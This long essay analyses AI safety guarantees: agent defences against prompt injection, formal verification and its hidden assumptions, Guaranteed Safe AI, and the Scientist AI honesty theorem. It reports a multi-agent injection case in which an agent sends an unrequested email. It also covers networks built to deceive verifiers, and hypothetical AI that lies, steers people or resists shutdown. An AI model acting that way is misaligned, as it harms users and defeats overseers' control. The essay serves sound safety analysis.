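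The first two agents to receive the hidden instruction treated it as data. The coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the extra email. On a benchmark of such systems, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. None succeeded when messages between agents also kept instructions and data apart. This separation reduced the number of completed tasks, though only modestly for the strongest models. A 0.2% success rate is a very good behavioural result, but even one successful attack disproves the structural claim that hidden instructions cannot change what the system does.

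In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that evaluation environments they had believed to be isolated were not. Even if an agent in an isolated environment cannot reach outside systems, somebody still has to verify that a particular environment is isolated.

Anderson required developers to prove that the design was secure, then demonstrate that each system built from it matched the design and did not bypass the check. For the dosing assistant, someone would have to confirm that match on every ward, and again after updates. If a ward still uses an old test version without the link-checker, the maker's design may still be secure, but it does not protect that ward's nurses.

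### Harms that cannot be written as forbidden operations

A serious objection to all these limits is that they cover only harms that somebody can describe in advance as forbidden operations. A program can block a dose above 100 mg, but no short program can block bad advice in general. Bloomfield and Rushby make the related point that guards need well-defined requirements to recognise an error.

Harm from something the system fails to do is particularly hard to handle. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that requires its agent to resolve or escalate every incident before it finishes. CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so they have no natural way to detect that the agent never made a required call.

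Before the agent's program runs, CaMeLoT converts the whole program into a finite set of states and checks every path through them, so it can reject a program in which some path never closes the incident. It also rejects some harmless programs because it simplifies loops. In a hospital, it could confirm that every path displaying a dose also displays a warning, but not that the warning is the one the patient needs.

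The objection shows that limits on operations cannot make a system safe in every respect. A narrow guarantee can still be worth having, because it applies whatever the model does. If the monitor meets Anderson's conditions, the nurse's screen will not show a dose above the maximum, even if the maker installs a worse model or an attacker finds a new way to mislead it. Instructions to the model cannot guarantee this. *NOMOS* reports tests in which 36.5% and 31.9% of attacks succeeded against two defences that changed only the prompt. Willison argues that even a 99% success rate is a failing grade in security, because attackers look for the remaining 1%.

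The value of a guarantee also depends on whether people keep using the system it covers. If the hospital's assistant refuses more than half of busy nurses' legitimate requests, they may turn to a general chatbot on their phones. The hospital's limit would still work as designed, but it wouldn't apply to the chatbot's answers.

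## What a mathematical proof of safety covers

The program that keeps doses above the formulary's maximum off the nurse's screen is only a few lines long, but testers could never try it with every possible drug and weight. Engineers can cover every case at once by formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. They describe the system and the specification in a formal language, and software checks each step of the proof. What they prove is always a conditional statement:

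If the system behaves as its formal model describes, and its surroundings meet the stated assumptions, then the specification holds.

A valid proof of safety establishes that if certain assumptions are true, then the system meets its specification. It gives no reason to believe the assumptions. If one of them is false, the conditional statement is still true, but it no longer shows that the specification holds. The theorem that the non-profit LawZero offers for Scientist AI is conditional in the same way.

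### A proof about one dosing rule

Suppose the program lowers any excessive dose to the listed maximum. Let *d* be the dose per kilogram in the formulary, *r* the weight in the patient's record and *M* the drug's listed maximum. The program displays

*D* = min(*d* × *r*, *M*),

and the specification is that *D* ≤ *M* for every drug and patient. The proof has two cases. If *d* × *r* is at most *M*, the program displays *d* × *r*, which is within the limit. Otherwise it displays *M* itself.

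Suppose that *d* is 1 mg per kilogram and the maximum should be 100 mg, but someone entered 1,000 in the formulary. The 70-kilogram patient on the ward that stores weights in pounds has a recorded weight of 154, so the program displays 154 mg, and the specification holds because 154 is less than 1,000. With the correct maximum, the program would display 100 mg, which is still 30 mg too much. The proof is valid in both cases because it treats *M* and *r* as plain numbers, and no step connects *M* with the drug's effects or *r* with the patient's actual weight.

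An engineer could write a better specification, *D* ≤ *d* × *w*, where *w* is the patient's real weight in kilograms. To prove it, she has to assume that *r* ≤ *w*, which is false on that ward. This doesn't make the patient safer, but it gives the hospital a written assumption that anyone can check by weighing the patient.

A program that displayed 0 mg for every patient would satisfy both specifications, so the maker needs to specify a lower limit too.

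### Where the bugs lay in verified systems

Engineers have verified much larger programs than this one, and the faults that remained were mostly in places the proofs did not cover. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that coordinate work across several computers. Each had a machine-checked proof. By reading and testing the code, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

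None of the bugs was in the verified protocols, the rules that keep the computers in agreement. Most were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the network and the disk, and a few were in the specifications and the tools that ran the proofs. The proofs relied on assumptions about the connecting code that turned out to be false. In the hospital, the equivalent would be a proven program that sends a dose of 7.5 mg to a display program that drops the decimal point.

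This is a good result for verification as well as a warning. Protocol errors are common in unverified distributed systems, and the proofs seem to have removed them from the verified ones. The remaining bugs were concentrated in a small part of the code, so Fonseca and colleagues could build a testing tool for that part. The tool detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

Developers can help by publishing what their proofs assume. The team behind seL4, a verified kernel (the core program of an operating system, which controls access to memory and hardware), does this on its website. Its list of assumptions includes the following:

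- the parts of the kernel written in assembly language, which the main proof doesn't cover, are correct;
- the hardware works as its manual describes, and nobody has tampered with it;
- the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly;
- the code that starts the kernel leaves it in the right initial state; and
- devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are either switched off or trustworthy.

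The team also warns that its confidentiality proof does not rule out leaks through timing. A buyer can ask who has checked each item on such a list. The narrow guarantee has held up well in practice. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a British research programme, that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by hired testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

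### Neural networks and rounding

Engineers can't read a neural network like ordinary code, but they can prove limits on its results because it is a calculation. They often try to prove that small changes to an image cannot change how a network classifies it. Formally, if *f*(*x*) is the class the network assigns to an image *x*, they try to prove that *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every image *x*′ in which no pixel differs from *x* by more than a chosen amount.

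Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found images that a network classified differently even though they were inside a range that had been verified as safe. The verifier had treated the network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. Jia and Rinard found the images by searching where the network was close to changing its answer.

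Some newer verifiers allow for rounding, but their guarantees can still fail on a real computer. In *No Soundness in the Real* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity point out that a verifier may correctly bound the exact mathematical result without bounding what a particular computer will output, because that depends on the precision and order of its additions. They built networks that detected such features of the computer and changed their behaviour accordingly, and these networks fooled every verifier they tested. Because they designed the networks to deceive, the result matters most to a buyer who has reason to distrust the supplier, and it doesn't show how often an ordinary network would break its guarantee.

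Scale is a greater obstacle for the dosing assistant, because these tools can only handle networks far smaller than a current language model. Even with a faster tool, somebody would have to define a good answer to a nurse's question as precisely as "the same class as the original image".

### Machine-checked proofs of the wrong statement

Proofs are checked most carefully in mathematics, where many researchers use Lean, a language for writing statements and proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows. AI systems now write many of these proofs, and because of the kernel, nobody has to trust those systems. But somebody still has to translate the original problem into Lean, and the kernel can't check whether the translation is right.

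Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI systems. Their software checked 13 versions of these collections, about 10,000 problems in all, and flagged 4,833 possible defects. For 398 of these, it produced evidence that a computer can check, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Several versions repeat problems from others, so the totals count some defects more than once.

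Some of the defects made problems trivial. One formal statement contained assumptions that contradicted each other, and since anything follows from a contradiction, a prover could prove it without doing the intended mathematics. Other defects came from Lean's conventions. When Lean subtracts a larger whole number from a smaller one, the result is 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. Suppose the maker of the dosing assistant wrote its specification as *M* − *D* ≥ 0, using whole numbers. If the maximum *M* is 100 mg and the displayed dose *D* is 154 mg, *M* − *D* is 0 and the condition holds, as it would for any dose. Lean would therefore accept a correct proof that the program met this specification.

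The software around the kernel can fail too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug, since fixed, that let Lean report success for a proof the kernel had never properly checked. At least three proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on the bug.

A prominent case of a proof that missed the intended problem came in November 2025. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for problem 124 on a website that collects problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn and Buzzard, 2025), a discussion on a forum for Lean users, Buzzard wrote that someone who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the formal statement was correct before everyone got excited.

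His caution was justified. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis when he wrote the problem down. Without that hypothesis, the problem followed from a known result, and Aristotle had solved this easier version. Leaving out a condition can make a problem easier if the condition limited what a solution was allowed to use. According to Tao, nobody had noticed the omission until Boris Alexeev of Harmonic ran Aristotle on the problem.

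Alexeev believed that the Lean statement was faithful to the conjecture on the website. This is compatible with Tao's account, because the statement could match the published words even though those words did not express the problem Erdős presumably had in mind. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the collection that supplied the Lean statement, mentions a different mistake, an unintended extra hypothesis. It did no harm because Aristotle's proof did not use it.

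Such errors are common even among specialists. That collection contains 7,559 statements, and its maintainers have corrected 291 that did not express the intended mathematics. More than four-fifths of these errors arose when an accurate original was translated into Lean.

The kernel itself is very good at checking proofs. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof that ChatGPT drafted and Aristotle put into Lean. The mathematicians noticed only afterwards that a step in the draft was wrong. They worked backwards from the Lean version and found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked.

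The best safeguard for the statements is to check them before anyone attempts a proof. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures have people review each statement and prove simple facts about its definitions. They also run automated provers on both the statement and its opposite, because a surprisingly easy proof or disproof often reveals a mistake. *h1* (2026) reports that an AI prover proved eight conjectures, but the prover's team had to repair two of the statements. One of the two had applied a measurement to the wrong graph.

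AI reviewers are not a sufficient check. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes building a Lean library for statistics, reports three false target statements that had survived several rounds of AI review. The AI kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples. The paper recommends treating repeated failure as a reason to check the statement again. A pharmacist could likewise test a dosing specification by listing some doses it should reject. Trying 154 mg would show that the condition *M* − *D* ≥ 0 is faulty.

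### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics argue that verifying software is impossible in principle, citing a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

"Never outputs more than 100 mg" is such a property, and no algorithm can decide it for every program. For any program *P*, we can build another, *Q*, that runs *P* without displaying its output and then displays 101 mg if *P* finishes. *Q* exceeds the limit exactly when *P* finishes. An algorithm that could check the limit for every program could therefore determine whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

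Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for all programs, but it allows a proof about a particular program, such as the two-case proof about the dosing rule, or a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". Advocates of verification reply that designers only need to verify systems they built to be verifiable, and can refuse to use the rest. This answers the objection, but it also means rejecting some harmless programs.

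The reply is less help with a language model, which nobody built to be verifiable. The obstacle there is that a model has far too many possible inputs to check, not Rice's theorem. If a model has a limit on the length of its input and output, it always finishes, and in principle somebody could run it on every possible input.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed using proofs to control powerful AI systems whose outputs affect the physical world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence by one of the paper's co-authors, describes three components:

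- a world model, which is a mathematical description of the AI system's surroundings that predicts what would follow from a given output;
- a safety specification, which states the required property in terms of that model; and
- a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification according to the model, possibly with a stated limit on the probability of failure.

The AI's outputs take effect only after they pass the verifier, so this works like the dosing assistant's software limits with a world model added. For the dosing assistant, the world model would have to describe the patients, nurses and pumps, all of which the assistant's maker left outside the system boundary.

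### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson published one of the most detailed criticisms of the proposal. He first objects that its guarantees would apply to a simplified model of the world, not to the world itself. Engineers verified software for the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that the program would run as designed, not that the landing would succeed.

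According to the published defence, every model is imperfect, but a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If the real system always stays within the range the model allows, a guarantee that holds for the whole range also holds for the real system. A backup can also take over when the running system departs from the model's predictions, as in the Simplex architecture.

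Allowing a wider range of conditions in the world model makes the guarantee more trustworthy but the system less useful. To cover the ward that stores weights in pounds, the dosing assistant's world model could allow the recorded number to be anything from the patient's weight in kilograms to 2.21 times that weight. A program that must never exceed 1 mg per kilogram would then have to divide every recorded weight by 2.21. The 70-kilogram patient recorded as 154 would correctly get about 70 mg, but a 70-kilogram patient recorded as 70 would get about 32 mg, less than half the right dose. Even this model would fail on a ward that records newborns' weights in grams, so somebody still has to find out how wards record weights, which a proof cannot establish.

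Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model, because predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a whole human body. The defence replies that scientists could ask the easier question of whether any of the virus's proteins can interact with proteins on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies. If the science is right, the check does simplify the problem, but it guarantees only that the virus cannot enter cells by the routes in the model. It would not rule out a sequence that encodes a toxin, which could do harm without infecting anyone.

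A related objection is that nobody can collect complete data about the starting state of the physical world. An exact prediction would require that data, but defenders of these proofs argue that engineers often need only an upper limit, which they can prove from incomplete data if the model allows for every value they did not measure.

Dickson also objects that advocates promise failure rates of zero where honest engineers would offer estimates, and that any guarantees would last only for short periods. According to the defence, engineers could instead prove a limit on the probability of failure, such as at most a 1% chance that a component exceeds 15 degrees. They could also approve a system for a limited time, after which it would shut down or enter a safe mode unless they verified it again. These are sensible ways to build a system, but the 1% is a probability within the model, and the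 proof puts no limit on the real probability if the model is wrong.

Dickson expects AI to help with writing proofs, but he doubts that it will soon help enough with the harder work of modelling the world and writing specifications. If that help arrives only with superintelligent systems, he argues, it will come too late. According to the defence, AI assistants can be expected to draft models and point out gaps in them. It cites rapid progress in proving theorems, including a rise from 26% to 63% in a year on miniF2F, a set of school-level competition problems. *Formal Conjectures* reports that systems now routinely solve over 99% of that set.

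This progress supports the part of the forecast that Dickson had already accepted. The evidence on his main point is mixed. AI tools now help write most new statements for Formal Conjectures and also find errors, but people still review every statement. Those statements concern mathematical objects, which have exact definitions, unlike a hospital ward.

Finally, Dickson asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes, since it might have a hidden fault or an altered circuit. The defence proposes cryptographic methods and trusted hardware, but these depend on the chip being sound, as attestation for an audit trail does. Ammann lists this problem among the programme's open challenges, writing that an outsider needs good reason to believe a proof concerns the system in question "and not some other system".

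The defence also limits the proposal's scope. Its author considers the approach unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally, and recommends it for systems such as electricity grids and supply chains. By that standard, the hospital assistant's dose calculation is a reasonable candidate for proof, but its free-text advice is not.

### What became of ARIA's programme

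Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million attempt to put these ideas into practice. Dalrymple originally led the programme. The first plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

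In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI systems. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had advanced faster than he expected, so many of the abilities the programme needed would probably appear without its help. He had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would reject every applicant. The £18 million set aside for those systems went to tools for writing and checking proofs.

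ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its first priority. One reason, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, was that the pace of AI had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple remains as technical adviser. In her May 2026 plan, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

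ARIA stopped before testing most of the original idea, so none of this shows that it was technically unworkable. The new priority suits formal methods better, because engineers can describe software far more exactly than a power grid. Ammann still hopes to move on to physical systems later. She also expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and part of the programme aims to help people audit them.

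The wider field is cautious about how soon such proofs could apply to the most capable models. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), which grew out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, includes verification among its priorities for AI safety research. The 2026 edition describes methods for proving numerical safety guarantees as "not currently common or practical for frontier AI systems", but recommends continued work on them, including proofs about the code that AI systems write and the software that contains those systems.

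## The safety argument for Scientist AI, premise by premise

The proofs that engineers can complete today mostly concern ordinary code or very small networks. But in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a large AI model trained in a certain way is very unlikely to end up with harmful goals that nobody gave it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, is the scientific director of LawZero, which is developing Scientist AI.

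Developers usually train a language model to imitate human text and then reward it for answers that people approve of. Bengio and colleagues worry that imitation passes on human drives such as self-preservation, and that reward teaches a model to steer people instead of informing them. Their alternative, Scientist AI, is built around a "Predictor", a neural network that only estimates how probable a statement is.

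### How the design is meant to work

The training data distinguishes "someone claimed X" from "X". Before training, software rewrites a web page's statement that the Earth is flat as a record that a named group made this claim on a certain date. It leaves measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as plain facts. For each recorded claim, the Predictor must also estimate the probability that the claim is true, because its truth is one possible explanation of why somebody made it. Bengio and colleagues list what this software must do but do not supply a finished version.

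Training pushes the Predictor towards a Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that someone should hold after updating their initial beliefs on all the data. Suppose that three websites give a drug's maximum dose as 400 mg. Before seeing them, the Predictor thought there was a 1% chance that this was right and a 99% chance that the maximum was 40 mg. If the maximum is 400 mg, there is a 90% chance that all three sites would say so. If it is 40 mg, there is a 1% chance that they all copied the same typing error. The posterior probability of 400 mg is then

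(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.48.

These figures are illustrative. A model that imitated the websites would write "400 mg", while an ideal Predictor would assign that answer a probability of about one half. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for every statement in a language, so the network approximates it. A score called the loss measures how far the network's estimates are from the posterior and reaches zero only when the two agree.

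The third part of the design is a property that Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance, which means that training takes no signal from the consequences of the Predictor's answers. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a system rewarded for the accuracy of its future predictions might lie to people to obtain more computing power, or kill everyone because an empty world is easier to predict. The Predictor therefore trains only on a fixed set of past data. Developers may not reward it for what happened after people used its answers, or choose between versions of it on that basis. They can add those events to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

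The Predictor still has to forecast the effects of its own answers, which is difficult when giving an answer can make it true. If voters trust the Predictor, for example, naming either candidate as the likely winner could decide the election. The developers address this by asking what would happen if the system published a given answer, and by having separate software with written rules choose between self-fulfilling answers. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say in *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, that answering such "what if" questions accurately is still an open problem.

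Finally, a guardrail withholds risky answers. The designers choose a harmful event *H*, such as the system reducing people's ability to shut it down. Before releasing an answer, the guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of *H* if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It converts each probability *p* to log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold. As an illustration, suppose releasing an answer would raise the probability of *H* from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The log-odds would rise by about 0.69, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

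### The bound

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a Predictor that understates the danger of certain answers can get them through. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H*, over the whole period of use, by more than a limit the designers have set. The comparison is with a system that withholds every answer. The theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

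P(dangerous) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

Both terms depend on sorting all possible Predictors into bands, grouping together those with nearly equal loss. The Predictors in a band are about equally far from the ideal posterior, but they make different mistakes.

- *R*_shell is the share of Predictors that are dangerous in the worst band, if someone picks Predictors at random in the way that training picks its starting point.
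- *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within any band.

If one in a million Predictors is dangerous in the worst band and training increases that share at most 100-fold, the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most 0.000001 × 100, or one in ten thousand. If training can increase the share a million-fold, the limit is 1, which is no guarantee. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured either the initial share or how much training can increase it.

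The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share in each band is at most *C*_bad times its starting share, which is at most *R*_shell. The overall probability is an average of these shares, weighted by how likely training is to end in each band, so it is also at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell. The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show that *C*_bad and *R*_shell are small, which requires separate arguments.

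*R*_shell compares a well-trained Predictor with the rare randomly initialised networks that happen to have an equally low loss. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee protects against anything a randomly initialised network could not do, except by incredible luck, and he asked what evil could come from such a network. This is easy to misread as a claim about typical random networks, which are harmless because they are incompetent. The networks in the comparison are competent, so incompetence can't be the reason that few of them are dangerous.

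### Which premises anyone can check

Formally, the theorem requires only that *C*_bad is finite and that training never produces a kind of Predictor that had zero probability at the start. The other premises either support the claim that the two terms are small or connect the result to a safe system. An outsider could check some of these premises much more fully than others.

| Premise | Status | What a check would involve |
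|---|---|---|
| The ideal posterior does not favour one outcome over an equally probable one | Satisfied by construction | Reading the proof, which follows from the definitions |
| Every answer passes through the guardrail | Satisfied by construction | Confirming that the deployed software matches the design |
| Training uses no signal from the consequences of answers | Checkable by inspecting training | Reading the training code and the rules for choosing between versions |
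| Training starts from a random network, not an existing language model | Checkable by inspecting training | Examining the records of the training run |
| "X is true" keeps its meaning on topics where the data contains only claims | Testable by experiment | Comparing answers across paraphrases, translations and contradictions |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare in every band (*R*_shell is small) | Argued for only | Searching for counterexamples, which could refute it but not confirm it |
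| Training does not favour dangerous Predictors (*C*_bad is small) | Argued for only | Looking for signs that training can pick them out |
| The ideal posterior, used behind the guardrail, is safe over a whole deployment | Argued for only | Analysing how the risks of many answers add up |
| Nobody has chosen the starting beliefs or the data to cause harm | Argued for only | Tracing the data's origins, which would cover only part of the question |

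Checking even the premises about training requires more than reading code. Suppose a company trained five versions of the Predictor, sold all five and kept the one that customers complained about least. It would be selecting a Predictor by its consequences, even though nothing in the training code referred to customers. An inspector would also have to know how people chose which versions to keep.

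Consequence-invariance also has a stricter mathematical definition, and inspection doesn't settle whether a system meets it. The definition concerns ways of relabelling future events that leave the past and all the initial probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for every future coin toss. A consequence-invariant Predictor gives the same answer to the relabelled question as to the original, and a consequence-invariant training process treats the Predictor and its relabelled version alike. Bengio and colleagues use the example of a marker that moves left or right along a line at random, with each published forecast influencing its next step. If the rules are the same in both directions, the Predictor cannot push the marker towards +5 from both sides, because that would favour +5 over −5. But it could steer the marker towards 0, which is its own mirror image. How much steering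 the definition rules out depends on how many such symmetries the world has.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement is "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior", meaning from the system's answers alone. They expect that developers could design a training objective that has the property by definition. They leave for future work exactly how the mathematical property relates to the plain rule against using consequences, so an inspector who confirms the rule has not yet confirmed the property.

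The premise about a whole deployment is easy to overlook because the guardrail checks one answer at a time. If each of 100 answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1, every answer would be below a threshold of 0.5. But if the effects added up, the total increase of 10 would turn a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2% (all figures are illustrative). Bengio and colleagues say designers must check or assume that this does not happen, and they suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers.

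### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

The argument for a small *R*_shell is that the harms in question require many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor acting as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, it might have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of them. If one Predictor in 100 makes any particular one of these 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all of them is

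0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

They present this as a rough illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the illustration's result depends almost entirely on that assumption. If one Predictor in 100 has failed to learn that constant flattery can harm a vulnerable person, that single gap could produce all 10,000 mistakes, and the share would be 1 in 100. Real mistakes probably fall between these extremes, and the range is too wide for the example to support any particular value of *R*_shell.

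A more detailed version of the bound shows what would have to be true. For a given band, it limits the dangerous share after training to

exp(*K* + *K*_μ + log *N* − *d*Ψ).

The last term, *d*Ψ, measures how rare the necessary pattern of mistakes is, and it grows with *d*, roughly the number of questions the Predictor can answer. The other three terms raise the limit. *N* is the number of different patterns that would lead to the harm, *K*_μ accounts for starting networks that favour such patterns, and *K* measures how well the information available during training happens to pick out dangerous Predictors. For illustration, if *d*Ψ is 200 and the other terms add up to 50, the limit is e^−150, which is practically zero. If *d*Ψ is only 40, the limit is e^10, which is far above 1 and so uninformative.

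Bengio and colleagues say that *d*Ψ could collapse if the harmful mistakes lie in directions that the loss barely penalises. They expect the opposite, because a Predictor that misjudges harm in a coordinated way should give contradictory answers to related questions and so receive a higher loss. For this reason, they require training to include a minimum share of safety questions. Both expectations are plausible, but neither follows from the design alone.

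### Experiments that could prove it wrong

The paper proposes a way to falsify the claim that *R*_shell is small. Researchers would initialize many networks at random, train many others independently, and record the loss of each. Testers would then search for dangerous Predictors within narrow bands of loss, especially those where training tends to end. Finding many in one band would falsify the claim, but finding none would leave it unproven, because the testers might not have looked in the right place. For *C*_bad, researchers could test whether the signals that guide training, such as the size of its corrections, predict which networks in a band belong to a stand-in for the dangerous set.

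Even searching for counterexamples is difficult, for two reasons. First, random networks almost never have a loss as low as a trained one's, so testers need special methods to sample from the relevant loss bands. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing some from statistical physics. Second, the definition of "dangerous" refers to the ideal posterior's estimate of harm, which nobody can compute. Testers would have to substitute their own judgement or another model, and the result would depend on that substitute.

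Bengio and colleagues report no results from these tests. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper in July, describes the experiments as proposals and calls the argument "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee".

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that, for its first systems, LawZero wants to train small models from scratch and to train existing language models further on the rewritten data, to see whether they become more honest without losing ability. He said that the guarantees require training from scratch, and that the mathematics probably will not apply to the early versions because they will not satisfy all the conditions. Good results would be useful behavioural evidence, but a buyer could not cite the theorem in support of these systems, and a product called "Scientist AI" will not necessarily meet the theorem's conditions.

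### What the claim leaves out

The theorem concerns one danger, which is that the Predictor itself acquires hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues state several exclusions:

- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, unless they happen to form a coordinated pattern;
- misuse by people who deliberately put an honest Predictor to harmful ends;
- agents built on top of the Predictor, and groups of Predictors that interact;
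- hostile questions and prompt injection; and
- hazards that the ideal posterior does not recognise.

Most of what a pharmacist worries about with the hospital's dosing assistant would fall under these exclusions. One wrong dose can kill a patient, and a single honest mistake is enough to cause one. The last exclusion would apply to the ward that stores weights in pounds. If nothing in the data suggested the mix-up, a dose of 154 mg would appear safe according to the ideal posterior. A Predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would release that dose, and under the theorem it would not count as dangerous.

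The framework also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, but it may not be during a cardiac arrest. Bengio and colleagues say that settings where not answering is also risky need a separate analysis.

The 2026 theorem does not cover agents, which matters commercially because companies mostly want systems that act. Other software could act as an agent by repeatedly querying the Predictor about which action would probably achieve a goal and then taking that action. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he is working on similar guarantees for agents.

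### Objections and replies

A common objection is that any system trained to predict well will learn that it can predict better by changing the world. Bengio and colleagues reply that training never rewards this, because the data is fixed before training starts and nothing the Predictor causes later can lower its loss. This answers the version of the objection in which training rewards influence.

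It is less effective against the possibility that a goal-directed process, which researchers call an inner optimiser, forms inside the network by accident. Training might favour planning, for example, because it is a compact way to predict what people will do. Bengio and colleagues answer that the bound applies whatever the source of the mistakes. An inner optimiser would still need to produce a rare pattern of misjudgements, and training would provide no signal towards that pattern. This is correct if *R*_shell and *C*_bad are small, so the remaining disagreement is over whether they are.

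Another objection is that the Predictor might represent a danger internally and still give it a low probability when asked. In reply, Bengio and colleagues point to the design's "Explainer", which proposes statements in ordinary language as possible reasons for an answer. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and training penalises it if the probabilities do not fit together. People can read these statements, so an agenda should be harder to conceal. Bengio and colleagues accept that the network could still encode beliefs that never appear in words, and say that their design only partly solves the problem.

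The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, which discusses an earlier version of the plan, argues that a system cannot learn what causes what without acting, because data showing that two things occur together fits several causal explanations. A commenter replies that some causal assumptions are easy to supply, such as that causes generally precede effects. Bengio and colleagues would also train the Predictor on the results of other people's experiments and let separate, audited software gather new information. This weakens the objection, though a system that relies on others' experiments may learn more slowly than one that chooses its own.

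The post also warns that if someone asked such a system how to cure cancer, it might recommend building an AI agent to do it. That answer could be honest, and whether the guardrail would block it depends on what the designers had listed as harm and whether the Predictor forecast that harm. Bengio and colleagues say that choosing the harmful event is very difficult, and they do not resolve how to do it.

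### The earlier harm bound

Some critics target a different theorem from the same research group. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024; published at UAI 2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues asked how a guardrail could limit the risk of an action when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. They compare the problem to consulting a committee in which one unknown member is right. Averaging the members' opinions could hide that member's warning, while always obeying the most fearful member would block almost everything. Their guardrail considers both how plausible each theory is and how much harm it predicts.

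It selects the theory *τ* with the highest value of

P(*τ* | data) × P(harm | action, *τ*, data)

and uses that theory's estimate of harm. Here is an illustrative case with three theories.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

The guardrail selects theory B, which predicts a 50% chance of harm. That estimate is high enough if A or B is true, but too low if C is. The theorem shows that if the observations are independent and come from the same source, the true theory will gain weight as they accumulate. From some point on, the selected theory will always predict at least as much harm as the true one. The theorem does not establish how many observations this takes. A second version does not require the observations to be independent.

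Both versions require the true theory to be among the candidates, with a starting probability above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note on an online forum, objects that this premise is as hard to verify as safety itself. Confirming it for a system that works in many areas of life would require showing that the system's model of the world is adequate wherever harm could arise, and anyone who could show that would hardly need the theorem. The note adds that there is no fallback guarantee if the premise fails.

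However, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues remark that if the true theory is missing, the weight will shift to whichever candidates are closest to it, in a precise statistical sense. This describes where the system's beliefs will settle, but it does not restore the limit on harm, because the closest theory may still be wrong about the one hazard that matters. The note's main objection to the earlier theorem therefore still stands.

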